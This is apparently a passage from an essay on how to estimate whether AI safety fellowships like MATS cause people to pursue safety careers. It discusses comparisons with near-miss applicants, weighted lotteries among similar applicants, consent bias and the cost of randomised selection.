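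Short research fellowships have enough people for such a study. MATS and Anthropic alone have had more than 700 fellows, so a study that pooled several programmes could plausibly include 400 who were close to a cutoff. The programmes would have to agree on what counts as safety research. Researchers should then compare fellows with near-miss applicants from the same programme and round, and average the differences. Otherwise they could confuse the effect of a fellowship with changes in who applies. *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that MATS's applicant pool grew from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts, so someone MATS rejected in 2026 may be as strong as someone it accepted earlier.

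An average pooled across programmes may not apply to any one of them. For example, twelve weeks with a mentor could have a large effect while five years of stipend has a small one, or the reverse.

### Why MATS's scored cutoff gives weak evidence

MATS's selection process for summer 2026 might suit a near-miss study. About 2,200 people applied, and a language model graded those who passed an initial screen. In the main track, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. About 600 people got past this stage. Mentors then reviewed and ranked applicants for their own projects, and MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list.

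The scored stage has hundreds of people on each side of its cutoff, but those who barely passed may have had almost the same chance of an offer as those who barely failed. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way, and none of the 892 people who fell short and had no other route to the last stage.

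Fourteen people are too few to settle the question. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that 19 percent of the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants at the last stage received an offer or a waitlist place. Some of them may have been selected by another route.

If passing the cutoff raises the chance of a fellowship by 10 percentage points, and a fellowship raises the chance of a safety career by 20 points, the share of applicants who go into safety would be only two points higher just above the cutoff than just below it (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). Detecting a gap that small would take about 9,800 people on each side, several times the number who applied.

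The cutoff is also not strict. In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 16 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants in the main track reached the last stage, as did 58 percent of the second-highest fifth. MATS advanced 14 people who had missed the cutoff but done very well on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. These applicants had strengths that the score missed, so comparing them with others who had the same score would be misleading.

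The final offers are better to study, because an offer at that stage leads directly to a fellowship. Researchers could pair the last person each mentor accepted with the first person on that mentor's waiting list. Even if all 63 people on the waiting list could be paired, the study could detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more. At 63 pairs per round, MATS would need six or seven rounds, or a little over two years, to reach 400 pairs. Mentors may also have ranked applicants on qualities that predict who stays in safety.

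### Lotteries among close applicants

A lottery would remove the worry about mentors' reasons. Suppose a funder accepts ten outstanding finalists, rejects the weak ones and is left with 20 people it can't confidently rank. If it picks ten of them at random, the winners and losers should on average be equally committed to safety, which similar publication records and panel scores can't guarantee.

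Chance already decides many close cases. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes research that simulated how 2,705 Australian grant applications would have fared with different reviewers. Of the 620 that won funding, 59 percent lost in some of the simulations. Applications to MATS also poorly predict how mentors later rate the fellows.

Several research funders already use lotteries. Since 2022, the British Academy has drawn the winners of its small research grants at random from applications that pass a quality check, and it later extended the trial to early-career researchers. Austria's national science fund uses a draw in its 1000 Ideas programme for high-risk research. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation that examined both funded and unfunded applicants, a comparison that AI safety programmes lack.

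A badly designed lottery can waste places. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an equal draw among everyone above a minimum standard may fund a weak proposal over a clearly better one. Wang's own results support this concern, since among 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected, those chosen by average reviewer score later drew more citations than those chosen at random. A fellowship should therefore limit the draw to applicants of similar strength, or give stronger applicants better odds.

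*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) proposes a lottery in which the chance of winning rises steadily with the score. In one example, four candidates compete for two places, and each candidate's chance is twice their score, minus 0.6, limited to between zero and one. A score of 0.4 gives a 20 percent chance, and a score of 0.7 gives an 80 percent chance. The funder sets the 0.6 so that the chances add up to the number of places.

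Researchers can still use such a lottery to measure the effect of an award, because they know everyone's odds. A winner who had a 20 percent chance of an award would count five times (1 ÷ 0.2), and a loser with the same chance would count 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8). This corrects for stronger applicants winning more often. Researchers would have to leave out anyone who was certain to win or lose, so the result would apply only to those in the draw.

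### Consent and applicants who go elsewhere

Applicants give their details to compete for a fellowship, not to have researchers follow their careers. A programme could ask for permission to do so on future application forms. For past rounds, it would need applicants' consent or another legal basis, and it should remove names before analysis and publish only group results.

Asking near-miss applicants for consent years later could distort the study, because those who work in safety may be more likely to agree. Suppose 50 of 100 near-miss applicants now work in safety, and 35 of them agree to take part, compared with 15 of the other 50. The study would then find 70 percent of near-miss applicants in safety instead of 50 percent, and the fellowship would look much less effective than it was.

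Many rejected applicants also join another programme or reapply successfully. Suppose 90 percent of applicants offered a place complete a fellowship, and 40 percent of near-miss applicants complete one through other programmes. If completing any fellowship raises the chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, the gap between the groups will be only ten points (0.20 × (0.90 − 0.40)). Ten points is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to expand one programme, because rejected applicants can still join others. Dividing that figure by the 50-point difference in completion rates gives the 20-point effect of completing any fellowship rather than none.

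Dropping the near-miss applicants who found another place would be a mistake. They are probably among the most committed, so leaving them out would make near-miss applicants as a group look less interested in safety than they really were.

### Whether randomising costs too much time

Ryan Kidd's worry about a weaker intake is more serious if a lottery decides many places or if mentors are good at judging borderline cases. Suppose MATS filled 100 of 120 places as usual and drew the other 20 by lottery from 40 borderline applicants. If the mentors' own choices would have done 5 percent better work than the people drawn, the programme would lose the equivalent of one fellow's work. The loss would be larger if mentors were good at spotting the rare person who goes on to found an organisation.

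Mentors would not have to take anyone they don't want, because a mentor could name two applicants who seemed equally promising and let MATS toss a coin. A draw can also save time. The British Academy introduced its lottery partly to reduce assessors' work.

The delay is harder to avoid. If a programme held a lottery in early 2027 and checked careers 18 months later, it would have no results until the second half of 2028. A funder who expects the next two years to be decisive has good reason to start with past applicants, whose careers researchers could check within months. Studying past applicants is also the only option for the two PhD programmes while they are paused.
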